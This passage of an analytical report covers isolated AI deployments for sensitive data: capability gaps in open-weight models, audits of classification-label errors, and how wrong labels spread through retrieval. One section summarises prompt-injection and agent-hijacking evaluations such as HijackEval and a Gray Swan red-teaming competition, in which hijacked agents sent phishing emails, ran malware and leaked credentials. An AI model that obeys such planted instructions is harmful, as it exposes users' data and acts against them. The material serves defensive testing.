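| Epoch AI, general index, since January 2026 | Best available at each date | 4 months on average |
| Barry, cybersecurity index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, general capability, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
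| CAISI, general capability, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

Some of the spread comes from the choice of questions. The developer's own data put DeepSeek V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier. When CAISI (2026) tested the same model on benchmarks it had fixed in advance, some of them not public, the lag was about eight months. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can choose which public results to report, and the questions may have ended up in the training data. Neither problem affects a clinic's own test set if the clinic keeps it private.

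A lag in months doesn't tell the clinic how many more errors to expect. CAISI's statistical model gets closer to this. It treats models like students sitting an exam, gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates the chance of success from the difference between them. On the scale that CAISI uses, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten:

p = 1/(1 + 10^(−(θ − δ)/400))

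CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task are about 14 times higher. The effect on the success rate depends on how hard the task is.

| GPT-5.5's success rate | Predicted rate for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|
| 99% | 88% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 50% | 7% |

The two models would do almost equally well on a very easy task, but the weaker model would nearly always fail a hard one. An organisation should therefore test each kind of task separately. A model that is eight months behind may be safe to use for pulling a date out of a letter, even if it is not safe to use for judging a radar site.

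The formula assumes that tasks differ only in difficulty, and CAISI's results show that this is too simple. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. The two models were also within a few points of each other on all three mathematics tests. But on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. An office's impression of the gap would therefore depend heavily on which test it used.

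Epoch AI ran a trial closer to ordinary office work. According to Mantell and Stewart, Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham gave six models 11 tasks from the group's own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and building data tools. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help. No model reliably met Epoch's standards. The best proprietary models did well on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, but the open-weight models struggled even with those. Eleven tasks with one attempt each are too few for precise estimates, and a research group's work is unusual. Still, the result suggests that a model a few months behind on an index can be noticeably worse at office work.

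Small organisations probably face a larger gap than any of these figures, because they can't run the leading open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Even at one byte each, the weights alone need about 3 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary server has. A clinic should therefore compare the outside model with the best one that fits on its own machine.

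### Resistance to planted instructions

A model can summarise harmless documents well and still follow a prompt injection in an imported one. CAISI calls this kind of attack agent hijacking when the model can act, for instance by sending messages or changing files.

CAISI's own test, HijackEval, puts a model in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers plant hostile instructions in this material and record whether the model carries out any part of the attacker's task. They first find which of 31 publicly known attacks works best on each model, then test that attack on separate cases, since a real attacker would choose the most effective one. A second test uses software that keeps adapting its attacks to the model.

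Early results for open-weight models were poor. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents based on the most secure DeepSeek model then tested were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than leading US models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. The announcement also praises American dominance in AI and omits the underlying rates, so the increase could be from 1 to 12 percent or from 5 to 60. Even so, the ratio is large enough that an office should run its own test before installing such a model.

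GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. None of the public attacks succeeded against it, and it withstood the adaptive attacks for longer than the other open-weight models CAISI tested, though not as long as the closed US models. CAISI worded this finding cautiously, and the adaptive test covered only one attacker's goal and one type of planted text. The US models also ran with their vendors' extra safeguards, while GLM-5.2 ran with none. That is a fair comparison of what an office would get by default, but an office that adds its own filters to GLM-5.2 might get a better result.

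In a public competition on a platform run by the company Gray Swan, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, including several from the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families and some open-weight ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attack succeeded against every model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the research paper on the competition, reports success rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts for the most resistant model to 8.5 percent for the least resistant.

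Even the low figure is worrying if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would give a 22 percent chance of at least one success at the 0.5 percent rate, and a 99 percent chance at the 8.5 percent rate. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from their failures. An earlier competition paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), reports success rates near 100 percent across many models. Isolation gives some protection, because an outsider cannot see how the model responds and use that to adjust the next attempt.

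That protection has limits. Anyone can download the same open-weight model and study it. CAISI also found that attacks which worked on the more resistant models in the competition often worked on less resistant ones, but rarely the other way round. A weak isolated model may therefore be vulnerable to an attack that someone developed against a strong public one.

### Whether stronger models resist better

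An office can't rely on capability benchmarks to estimate a model's resistance to attack, because the evidence that resistance rises with capability is mixed. In the Gray Swan competition, robustness did not consistently rise with capability, and the model's family and training seemed to matter more. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also found little consistent connection between capability and robustness.

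A model's size is also an unreliable guide to how well it resists planted instructions. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of these attacks published in October, larger Llama and Gemma models resisted better than smaller ones, but larger Qwen models did worse. Attacks succeeded 10.4 percent of the time against a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, 20.9 percent against one with 14 billion and 25.7 percent against one with 32 billion. The smallest of the three was also the newest, so better training may explain its result. If so, a small recent model could be safer around hostile text than a large old one.

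A low attack success rate can also mean that the model is too weak to carry out the attack. *INFUSE* separates runs in which the model recognised a planted instruction from those in which it was unable to carry the instruction out. For example, a model that cannot send email correctly cannot email a stolen file, but it is also of little use to staff. Testers should therefore record how well the model does its proper task on the same documents. If the success rates of both the attack and the task are low, the model is probably weak rather than secure.

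*CAVEAT* (2026), a September study of AI agents shopping in a simulated store designed to steer them towards worse purchases, provides the best evidence that stronger models resist better. At low reasoning effort, meaning little computation before each answer, the three GPT-5.6 models chose the best product 0, 11.7 and 51.7 percent of the time, from smallest to largest. More reasoning raised the largest model's rate to 90 percent. But three sizes of the older GPT-5 all scored zero, so size alone was not enough. Steering a shopper also differs from planting an outright command, and a model might resist one and not the other.

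Isolated tiers often have few chips, so a busy office may turn down the model's reasoning effort to shorten the queue. This may make the model much easier to mislead than it was when the security team tested it at high effort. The office should test the model at the setting it will use on its busiest day.

The clinic should also test for the harms possible on its own network. Most published tests count stolen data and fraudulent payments, but on an isolated network a false summary or a deleted file may be the greater danger. The clinic could take copies of its test letters, insert an instruction to leave out the patient's allergy, and count how many summaries leave it out. It can use the same severity grades and confidence interval as before.

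If the model does badly, the clinic has options besides replacing it. In a small trial of defences in *INFUSE*, clearly marking off imported text from the user's instructions made attacks less successful on all five models. Giving the model fewer permissions would also limit the damage from attacks that still work.

### What a frozen model misses

Test results go out of date even if nobody changes the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. Twenty-nine days later, it was 93 days behind. By Raschka's measure, any frozen model falls another day behind each day, but the difference in performance grows only when somebody releases a stronger model.

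The model also lacks information about events after its training, such as a newly approved drug or a change of government. A library of documents can fill many of these gaps if someone keeps it up to date. The clinic can test for gaps in recent information by including a few letters that depend on it.

A frozen model can become easier to hijack as attackers learn. According to the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan ran its hijacking competition repeatedly between late 2025 and August 2026. Developers can use the results to train their next models. A frozen model gets neither that training nor the filter updates that a cloud vendor may make. A perfect score against last year's planted instructions is therefore weak evidence that the model will resist this year's.

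Published assessments may not show how easily a model can be hijacked. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of the leading open-weight model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focuses on the model's skill in cybersecurity, but a model that is good at finding software flaws can still be easy to hijack.

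If the clinic freezes a model on its own server, its test results for ordinary letters remain valid until it changes the weights, the settings, the tools or the kind of letter. A cloud vendor can replace a model overnight, and the clinic's earlier results would then no longer apply. The clinic should still check that the installed file is identical to the one it tested, because anyone who controls the server can alter an open-weight model, including by removing its safeguards.

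The clinic should repeat the full test after any such change, and try new planted instructions every few months even if nothing has changed. Before bringing a new open-weight model into the isolated tier, the clinic can test it on a separate machine outside, using only the synthetic letters. If the new model makes at least as many serious errors as the old one and is no better at resisting planted instructions, the clinic can avoid carrying another large file across the gap.

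## Assigning sensitivity labels and measuring how often they are wrong

An isolated model is only useful if the right work reaches it. In most tiered arrangements, that depends on the sensitivity label, a mark on data that indicates how much harm its disclosure would do and so which tiers may process it. If the label is too high, harmless work goes to the isolated tier needlessly, and if it is too low, a secret may go to a vendor's cloud. US auditors have checked government labels for decades and found enough errors that anyone who designs tiers should plan for them.

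### How people and software assign labels

The DoD Inspector General's *DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2013) sets out six steps for deciding whether to classify a piece of information for the first time. The official first checks that the government owns or controls the information. The official then checks that it falls into one of eight categories, such as weapons systems or intelligence sources, and may not classify it to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment. Next, the official decides whether disclosure could damage national security, chooses a level based on how bad the damage would be, and sets a date or event that will end the secrecy. Finally, the official tells others about the decision, usually by writing a classification guide.

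A guide works rather like a price list. These invented entries might cover the radar site:

| Fact | Level | Secrecy ends |
|---|---|---|
| The site exists | Unclassified | Not applicable |
| The radar was active on a given day | Secret | After 10 years |
| The name of the informant who reported it | Top Secret | No fixed date |

The analyst looks up each fact in her report and marks every paragraph with its level, which is called portion marking. Under the high-water mark rule, the whole report takes the highest of these levels. She also lists her name, the guide or document she relied on, and when the secrecy ends.

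In a tiered system, portion marks show which paragraphs could safely go to a stronger outside model. Staff do not always apply them properly. In a report on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal, the DoD Inspector General (2025) recommended that a command's security office review its procedures for portion marking.

Software can do some or all of this work. A template or email program may fill in a default label, and a marking tool may offer a menu and format the label the user picks. A scanner can look for patterns such as patient numbers. More advanced programs read the text and propose a level. In 2023, the US Air Force ordered a program that would sort complex documents and mark them according to government policies (The Defense Post, *Polysentry Receives US Air Force AI Data Management Contract*, 2023).

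### Faulty markings and wrong levels

Auditors count many kinds of error, and most of them have no effect on where the work goes. The radar report could go wrong in any of these ways:

| Error | Effect on the choice of tier |
|---|---|
| The line citing the guide is missing | None, but nobody can easily check the label |
| The date for ending secrecy is wrong | None at first; later the report may stay isolated too long, or leave too soon |
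| The header is missing | Staff or software may treat the report as unlabelled and send it to a commercial model |
| The label says Secret, but every fact is public | The report goes to the isolated tier needlessly |
| The label says Unclassified, but the report reveals that the radar is active | A secret goes to a commercial model |

The last two rows, over-labelling and under-labelling, are the errors a tier designer most needs to count. A missing header is a formatting error, but it can do as much damage as under-labelling if a program reads the header to decide where the file may go.

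### Audits of classified documents

For its 2006 audit, GAO examined 111 documents that five offices of the Secretary of Defense had classified between September 2003 and June 2005. Two analysts independently checked each document against a list of up to 16 items. They agreed on more than 90 percent of the items, and a third analyst settled the rest.

GAO found at least one marking error in 93 documents, or 84 percent. The most relevant figure for choosing a tier is the 29 documents, or 26 percent, in which GAO questioned the classification decision, most often because some of the information did not seem to need protection or because similar facts in the same document had different labels.

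A questioned label may still be right. The offices replied about 17 of the 29 documents. They conceded that the information in five was unclassified and that a sixth should drop from Secret to Confidential. Both sides therefore agreed that 6 of the 111 documents, or about 5 percent, had the wrong level. The true share in this sample probably lies between 5 and 26 percent. GAO warned that the results do not apply to the whole department, and it had chosen these offices partly because it expected them to follow the rules better than most.

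The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the US government, examined more than 1,000 documents in 2008. It found the decision to classify open to question in over 25 percent of them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Basic Failures Abound in Classification Program*. That is reassuringly close to GAO's 26 percent, but both figures count doubtful decisions, not confirmed errors.

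In 2013 the DoD Inspector General reviewed 220 classified documents and found discrepancies in 70 percent. Only 23, about 10 percent, were misclassified or over-classified, so the 70 percent figure would greatly overstate how much work goes to the wrong tier. Every email in the review had some error of marking or classification, partly because email programs supplied a default label that users accepted without thinking. One template automatically marked a report Secret when its only content was that there was "nothing significant to report."

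All three reviews started with documents that already had a classified label, so they could find over-labelling but not secrets in unlabelled files. An organisation that wants to know how often secrets reach its commercial tier has to search the files it believes are harmless.

FAS's *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* makes a more basic criticism, that the inspector general examined how officials classify information but neglected what they classify and why. FAS, which campaigns against excessive secrecy, asked the inspector general to withdraw the report. That seems excessive, since the counts are useful, but the criticism is sound. If a classification guide says to mark a document Secret, a document with that marking passes the audit even if its contents are harmless. In 2004 a senior Pentagon official gave Congress a much higher estimate, saying that perhaps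 half of all information was over-classified, including information just one level too high. This was her personal judgement and wasn't based on a sample, but it at least addressed whether the secrecy was necessary.

### Errors in the guides

Even a careful analyst will choose the wrong label if her classification guide is wrong. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Development and Maintenance of Department of Defense Security Classification* (2022) selected 50 guides. Officials could not find three of them and had not properly cancelled four others that they no longer needed. Of the remaining 43, 34 failed to identify the classification level of information, and 20 had missed the required five-year review and update. Officials had written 38 of the 43 without checking existing guides for similar information, so two guides could give the same fact different levels.

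The auditors projected from a sample of 50 that all 1,501 of the department's guides had at least one error, which is slightly more than the sample can support. If about 6 percent of all guides had no errors, a simple random sample of 50 would still have a 5 percent chance of including none of them. The audit also counted administrative lapses that would not mislead an analyst, such as failing to send a copy to the central library. The missing levels are still serious, because people open a guide mainly to look up the level.

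### Audits of controlled unclassified information

Personnel files and other controlled unclassified information need labels too, and the Defense Department's own figures on labeling differ sharply from its inspector general's. Each document should have a box on its first page, called a designation indicator, that names the type of information and the office responsible. According to the DoD Inspector General's *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information* (2026), the department's components reviewed more than 48,000 documents from 2023 and reported that 9 percent lacked the box. Of 26,000 documents from 2024, they reported that 11 percent lacked it.

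The watchdog's auditors had found a far higher rate when they checked documents themselves. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Implementation and Oversight of the Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) found that 48 percent of 300 documents had no box and 46 percent had no header and footer. The sample was not statistical, and three of the nine offices that supplied documents accounted for 110 of the 145 missing boxes. Officials at all three partly blamed databases or templates that still inserted an older label, "For Official Use Only". At two other offices, only 4 of 79 documents lacked the box.

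An office should check for faulty templates before it blames careless staff, because one bad template can mislabel thousands of documents. Correcting the template can fix the problem for every new document.

The 2026 review also found needless restrictions. The DoD Inspector General sorted more than 100 documents about a single operation into 40 types. Only 12 types had the box, and all 12 restricted who could see the document. Eight allowed access only to federal employees, or to federal employees and contractors, which, read strictly, excluded Congress. The Inspector General partly blamed this on confusing training and recommended that staff use no restriction unless they have a reason for one.

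| Review | Sample | Faulty markings | Level wrong or in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2006 | 111 classified documents | 84% | 26% questioned; 5% conceded |
| Information Security Oversight Office, 2008 | More than 1,000 classified documents | Not given here | Over 25% questioned |
| DoD Inspector General, 2013 | 220 classified documents | 70% with any discrepancy | About 10% |
| DoD Inspector General, 2023 | 300 controlled unclassified documents | 48% without the box | Not assessed |

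### Why people label too high

Under the 2009 executive order, an official who has significant doubt about the right level should choose the lower one, but many people choose the higher. For the 2013 review, the inspector general's team questioned people who write classified documents. More than 60 percent had seen similar information at different levels, and most of those had resolved the conflict by copying the higher label, an approach the report calls "better-safe-than-sorry".

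A small calculation shows why. Let p be the chance that a document is sensitive, H the harm if it gets too low a label, and D the cost of isolating it needlessly. The organisation does best to choose the higher label when the expected harm of a low label exceeds the expected cost of a high one:

pH > (1 − p)D, or p > D/(H + D)

If a leak would be 99 times as harmful as needless isolation, the organisation should choose the high label whenever p is above 1 percent. But a leak could end the career of the employee who picks the label, while a needless Secret label would barely affect her. With D at zero, the high label is safer for her even if the chance of harm is tiny.

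Agencies have done little to change this. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, or CIGIE (2019), compared reviews of 13 federal agencies from 2013 and 2016. The reviewers found no agency that had rewarded staff for accurate classification, and they reported no penalties for errors. Colleagues seldom correct the errors either. In 2013, the DoD Inspector General examined 254 guides online, and only 37.5 percent explained how to challenge a label. FAS reports just 436 formal challenges across the executive branch in 2008.

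Tiered AI could weaken or even reverse the bias towards over-labelling. If a Secret label means that an employee must use a slow model without web search, over-labelling makes her own work harder. She may then label more accurately, or she may label a sensitive document too low so that she can keep using her favourite assistant. An organisation should check for both after it introduces tiers, because audits from before language models cannot show which effect is stronger.

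### The UK's move to fewer levels

Another way to reduce errors is to give people fewer choices. In April 2014 the UK government replaced its six classification levels (counting unclassified) with three: Official, Secret and Top Secret. Official covers most of the government's work, from routine letters to material that would once have been Restricted. Staff did not have to mark routine Official documents, which eliminated many marking errors. The reform also aimed to let departments use ordinary commercial technology for most of their work.

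Fewer levels mean fewer boundaries to misjudge, but each remaining mistake matters more. Under the old scheme, an official unsure about a document could choose Confidential, between Restricted and Secret. The reform removed Confidential, so the same document now has to go up to Secret, with its separate and expensive computers, or down to Official. The government also kept a handling mark, Official-Sensitive, for material that needs extra care, which in practice restores part of the lost distinction.

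The government does not seem to have published error rates from before and after the change, so it is hard to say whether labels became more accurate. The reform is still a useful precedent for a small organisation. A clinic with two tiers needs only one boundary, and labels that do not change where a document goes give staff more chances to make mistakes.

### The Pentagon's automated classification pilot

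On 5 October 2026, US Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-assisted tools from the Air Force. The trial must start within six months, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). Feinberg wrote in his memo that current procedures lead to incorrect labels, which keep data stuck in separate systems and slow the release of information to the public. If the trial succeeds, ACME is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all of the Defense Department's original classification decisions.

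That phrase could mean a shared library of decisions that people have made, or a system that makes the original decisions itself. The library would fix an old problem. In 2005 the department's central library held an estimated 1,400 classification guides, while the organisations that GAO visited reported more than 2,200. A system that makes original decisions would be far more radical, since the rules reserve those decisions for specially authorised officials.

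It is also unclear how much of ACME already exists. Lawrence describes it as a system that the Air Force recently developed. Yet on 28 August the Air Force was asking companies whether they had the skills and mature technology to build such a system, and gave them a week to answer, according to IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*. The request cited the need to share data quickly during military operations and mentioned a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. By 24 November, the department was rolling the system out, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

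Josh Wallin, a defence researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce both over-labelling and under-labelling. He also expected that most information is not sensitive enough for an error to matter much. But he warned that an AI system could make mistakes faster than people, and that allies with weaker security might receive secrets as a result. Faster declassification could also help an adversary piece together a secret from harmless fragments. Wallin also questioned the pilot's short length.

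The Pentagon did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which AI models the trial would use, and neither the memo's reported contents nor the Air Force's request includes an accuracy figure. The old templates show why that figure is necessary. An error in a reference that the whole department uses would spread to every document that relies on it, whereas a careless analyst mislabels only her own documents. The pilot could measure accuracy if officials had experts label a random set of documents without seeing ACME's answers, then counted how often ACME's labels were too high and how often they were too low.

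### How accurate automatic labelling is

*Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, a September 2025 report by Gelbard and Hamilton from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, contains some of the few published measurements of labeling accuracy on real government secrets. They trained several models on declassified documents and tested whether the models could recover the original classification level. DeBERTa, a small language model, performed best. It correctly identified just over 70 percent of the Top Secret documents and would have given a lower level to the rest, more than a quarter of them.

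Its macro F1 score was 0.75. Each level's F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of documents given that level that belong there. The macro score is the unweighted average across levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one.

A current frontier model might do considerably better than DeBERTa, which dates from 2020, but unreliable labels would still be a problem. The researchers judged accuracy against labels that people had assigned, and the audits suggest that perhaps one in ten such labels, or more, is wrong. A model trained on them learns to over-label as people do, and may be scored as wrong when it is right and the original official was wrong. Gelbard and Hamilton acknowledge this uncertainty and suggest that future systems look up official guidelines as they work, which should help only if someone corrects the guidelines first.

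### Why most alarms can be false

Most prompts are harmless, which makes it harder to use a detector that checks prompts before they leave the organization. Suppose staff write 100,000 prompts, of which 2 percent are sensitive. The detector flags 95 percent of the sensitive prompts (its recall) and 5 percent of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate), and sends every flagged prompt to the local tier.

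| | Flagged, sent to the local tier | Not flagged, sent outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensitive** | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |
| **Harmless** | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| **Total** | 6,800 | 93,200 | 100,000 |

The detector lets 100 sensitive prompts out and sends 6,800 prompts to the local tier, 72 percent of them needlessly. This happens because harmless prompts outnumber sensitive ones by 49 to 1, so a small fraction of them is still a large number. In general, if s is the share of prompts that are sensitive, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then:

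needless share = f(1 − s)/(rs + f(1 − s))

If 20 percent of an office's prompts were sensitive, only 17 percent of the same detector's alarms would be false, but it would let out 1,000 sensitive prompts instead of 100. An office therefore can't learn much from a vendor's accuracy figures until it knows what share of its own prompts are sensitive. Overall accuracy is especially misleading, because a program that never flagged anything would be right 98 percent of the time in the first office.

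Most detectors have an adjustable threshold. Lowering it catches more secrets but also raises more false alarms, as these invented settings for the first office show.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Sensitive prompts let out | Sent to local tier | Needless share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 1% | 400 | 2,580 | 38% |
| Middle | 95% | 5% | 100 | 6,800 | 72% |
| Low | 99% | 15% | 20 | 16,680 | 88% |

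Moving from the middle threshold to the low one keeps 80 more sensitive prompts inside but also diverts 9,800 more harmless ones to the local model, about 122 for each extra sensitive prompt kept inside. This is worthwhile if the local model is nearly as capable as the outside one, because a needless diversion then does little harm. If the local model often gets things wrong, the 9,800 diversions could do more harm than the 80 leaks would have. The office needs to measure the capability gap between the two models before it can set the threshold sensibly.

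The clinic also needs to measure how many sensitive prompts the detector misses. Only about one in 900 of the 93,200 prompts that went outside was sensitive, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of them at random would expect to find one. It would be more efficient to write 300 sensitive prompts about invented patients and run them through the detector. If the detector caught 285, its recall would be 95 percent, with a confidence interval from about 92.5 to 97.5 percent. The test should include hard cases, such as a prompt that never names the patient but mentions a rare disease and a village that together identify him.

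## Tracing how labelling errors spread

A wrong label on one document can change the labels of many others. Staff have always copied labels from their sources, but AI assistants speed this up. An assistant may read 20 documents to answer one question, then save an answer that assistants will read when handling later requests.

### The path of a wrong label

Suppose the government announces that the radar site exists, but an old classification guide still lists its existence as Secret. An official who is planning road repairs names the site in a schedule and, following the guide, marks the schedule Secret. The office's search index, a copy of its documents arranged so that software can find relevant passages, stores the schedule with that label.

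The analyst then asks her assistant about traffic in the area. The search puts the schedule and 19 public documents into the model's context, the text the model reads before it answers. The context counts as Secret, so the request goes to the isolated model. The answer counts as Secret too, even if it doesn't mention the road repairs. The assistant saves the answer, and any later request that retrieves it will also go to the isolated tier.

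An error in the other direction spreads the same way. If the guide wrongly lists the radar's activity as Unclassified, a report that the radar was active on Tuesday goes into the lower store. The assistant sends it to an outside model along with 19 harmless documents. If the summary repeats the secret, the lower store holds two copies of it, and correcting the report's label does not affect the summary.

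Marking software can also introduce labelling errors that spread in the same way. According to CIGIE, the 2016 reviews of federal agencies found marking tools that were inaccurate or out of date.

### Why labels rise and rarely fall

The analyst's context became Secret because of the high-water mark rule. If a context contains n documents with levels L₁ to Lₙ, then:

L(context) = max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ)

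Adding a document can raise this maximum but never lower it. The rule dates from 1969 and originally relabelled every file a user had open. If someone writing a confidential report checked a word in a shared dictionary, the dictionary became Confidential. A colleague writing a secret report could later make it Secret by doing the same, and then nobody without a clearance could use it.

Some systems label a document with a list of permitted readers instead of a level. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that text combining several documents may then go only to people on every list. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. With 20 files, the list could shrink to just the person who asked for the summary.

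The rule is this cautious because nobody can reliably tell which documents influenced a model's answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result "label explosion", where every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer help anyone make decisions. Software raises labels automatically, but lowering one usually requires an authorised person to read the text and accept responsibility for the decision.

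Though cautious, the rule gives little protection against under-labelling, because the highest of several labels that are too low is also too low. A mislabelled secret stays inside only if a document correctly labelled Secret happens to be in the same context.

### The arithmetic of 20 documents

Suppose an office's documents are all harmless, but 5 percent carry a Secret label, which is about the lowest error rate that the audits of classified documents support. If p is the share of documents with a wrong label and a request draws on n of them, the chance that at least one is wrong is:

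P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5 percent of documents are over-labelled, about 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰) of requests that draw on 20 documents will include at least one of them and go to the isolated tier needlessly. The same formula applies to secrets in the lower store. If 1 percent of its documents are under-labelled, about 18 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰) of 20-document contexts will expose at least one.

| Documents per request | Contexts moved needlessly, 5% over-labelled | Contexts exposing a secret, 1% under-labelled |
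|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |

An office could avoid the needless moves by limiting the assistant's search to the lower store. The request would then stay with the stronger model, but on average the search would miss one of the 20 relevant documents, and nothing would alert the model or the analyst to the gap.

Saved summaries make the problem worse. Suppose the next request draws on 18 original documents and two earlier summaries, each based on 20 other documents. The request depends on 58 originals, and the chance of a needless move rises from 64 to 95 percent. The chance of exposing an under-labelled secret rises from 18 to 44 percent if the summaries include every secret in their sources. Many summaries will leave the secret out, so 44 percent is an upper estimate.

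### When errors come in groups

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so one wrong label doesn't change the chance of another. Real errors tend to cluster, because a faulty guide or template affects every document on its subject, and a search tends to retrieve documents on one subject. The table shows three offices that each over-label 5 percent of their documents. In each office, every request draws 20 documents from a single folder.

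| Pattern of errors | Contexts with at least one | Wrong labels in each affected context |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 1.6 on average |
| Half the documents in one folder out of ten | 10% | 10 on average |
| All the documents in one folder out of twenty | 5% | 20 |

When errors cluster, far fewer requests go to the wrong tier, but the team that uses the bad folder has to use the isolated model for everything. With under-labelling, clustering could cut the share of exposed contexts from 18 percent to 1 percent, but each of those contexts would expose 20 secrets. An office that checks documents at random would find the same error rate in all three cases, so it should also check a random sample of contexts to see how often the errors affect real work.

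Popular documents need extra attention. If half of all requests retrieve the staff directory, one wrong label on it moves half of all requests.

Having an AI model assign the labels can also produce correlated errors. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in an invented clinic with 105 documents and 24 people, where a simple program decided from the labels alone who could see each document. Each label therefore affected 24 of the 2,520 decisions. With labels written by a person, the program followed the clinic's policy perfectly. When AI models wrote the labels instead (six models in seven set-ups), the program wrongly released a document in between 9 and 64 decisions and wrongly refused one in between 26 and 100.

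Running a model five times and taking a majority vote did not reliably help. Claude Sonnet 5 caused 46 to 64 wrong releases in single runs and 66 after the vote. GPT-5.4 caused the same nine wrong releases in every run. Voting removes errors that vary from run to run but leaves the ones a model makes consistently. One person wrote the reference labels, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements. Even so, an office that adopts a single labelling system, as the Pentagon may do with ACME, should expect the system's errors to be correlated.

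### Harmless facts that reveal a secret together

Documents that are each labelled correctly can still reveal a secret when combined. Suppose a fuel invoice, a staff rota and an electricity bill for the radar site are all correctly labelled unclassified. Together they may show which nights the radar was running, which is secret. This problem is called aggregation, or the mosaic effect. The high-water mark rule misses it because the rule gives the combination the highest label among the three documents, which is still unclassified.

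*Profiling for Pennies* (2026), a study of AI agents that build profiles of people, gives an everyday example. A researcher posts a conference acceptance email with her name hidden and says it is her first paper. Another of her posts praises the food near campus, and the site displays her city. The conference publishes a list of papers with their authors and universities. An agent that combines all three can work out who she is, although no single source reveals it.

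A capable model that reads many documents makes such discoveries more likely. Twenty documents form 190 pairs that might reveal something together, and 200 documents form 19,900. A clerk who saw the invoice in March and the rota in June would probably never connect them. The ability to make these connections also makes the assistant useful to an intelligence analyst, so an office can't just remove it.

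Someone outside the office can also combine the information. In *MosaicLeaks* (2026), research agents read private company documents and search the web for related facts. Each search may look harmless, but someone who sees all of them can reconstruct private information. A detector that checks one prompt at a time can also miss such combinations, since the analyst could send the invoice on Monday and the rota on Tuesday.

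The 2009 executive order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something secret, but someone has to think of the combination first. *SafeFlow* (2026), a security system for groups of AI agents, has an extended set of labels that covers aggregation, but software still has to detect the dangerous combination. Comparing the finished summary with the classification guide, whatever the labels of its sources, is a useful extra check. Ideally, the summary is both written and checked on the isolated tier, because if an outside model writes it, the vendor has already received all the pieces by the time it is checked.

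### Which errors people notice

| | Label too high | Label too low |
|---|---|---|
| Who notices | The user, who sees a slower or poorer answer but may not know why | Often nobody in the office; an outsider who finds the secret may keep quiet |
| How soon | Often the same day | Perhaps after years, or never |
| Whether anyone can undo it | The office can correct the label, but a decision based on a poor answer may stand | The office can correct the label but cannot make an outsider forget the secret |

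Over-labelling is easier to notice, but staff rarely complain about it. An AI system could help by showing the user which document raised the label and providing a button to challenge the label. The analyst might recognise at once that a road-repair schedule is harmless.

No such button would help with under-labelling, because a request that goes to the strong model looks like a success. The office should check data before it leaves, because it can't take the data back. The system in *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), which controls an AI agent's commands, holds changes to files in a temporary layer where a person can still reject them, but checks each network request before sending it.

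### Marking paragraphs instead of documents

Portion marking can prevent many needless moves. Suppose each over-labelled document has ten paragraphs and only one of them is marked wrongly. If the search retrieves 20 single paragraphs instead of 20 whole documents, the error rate falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and the share of contexts that move falls from 64 percent to about 10 percent.

This only works if staff mark paragraphs accurately, and they have ten times as many marks to get right. Splitting a document can also hide the meaning of a paragraph. "It was active on Tuesday" looks harmless without the preceding sentence, which names the radar.

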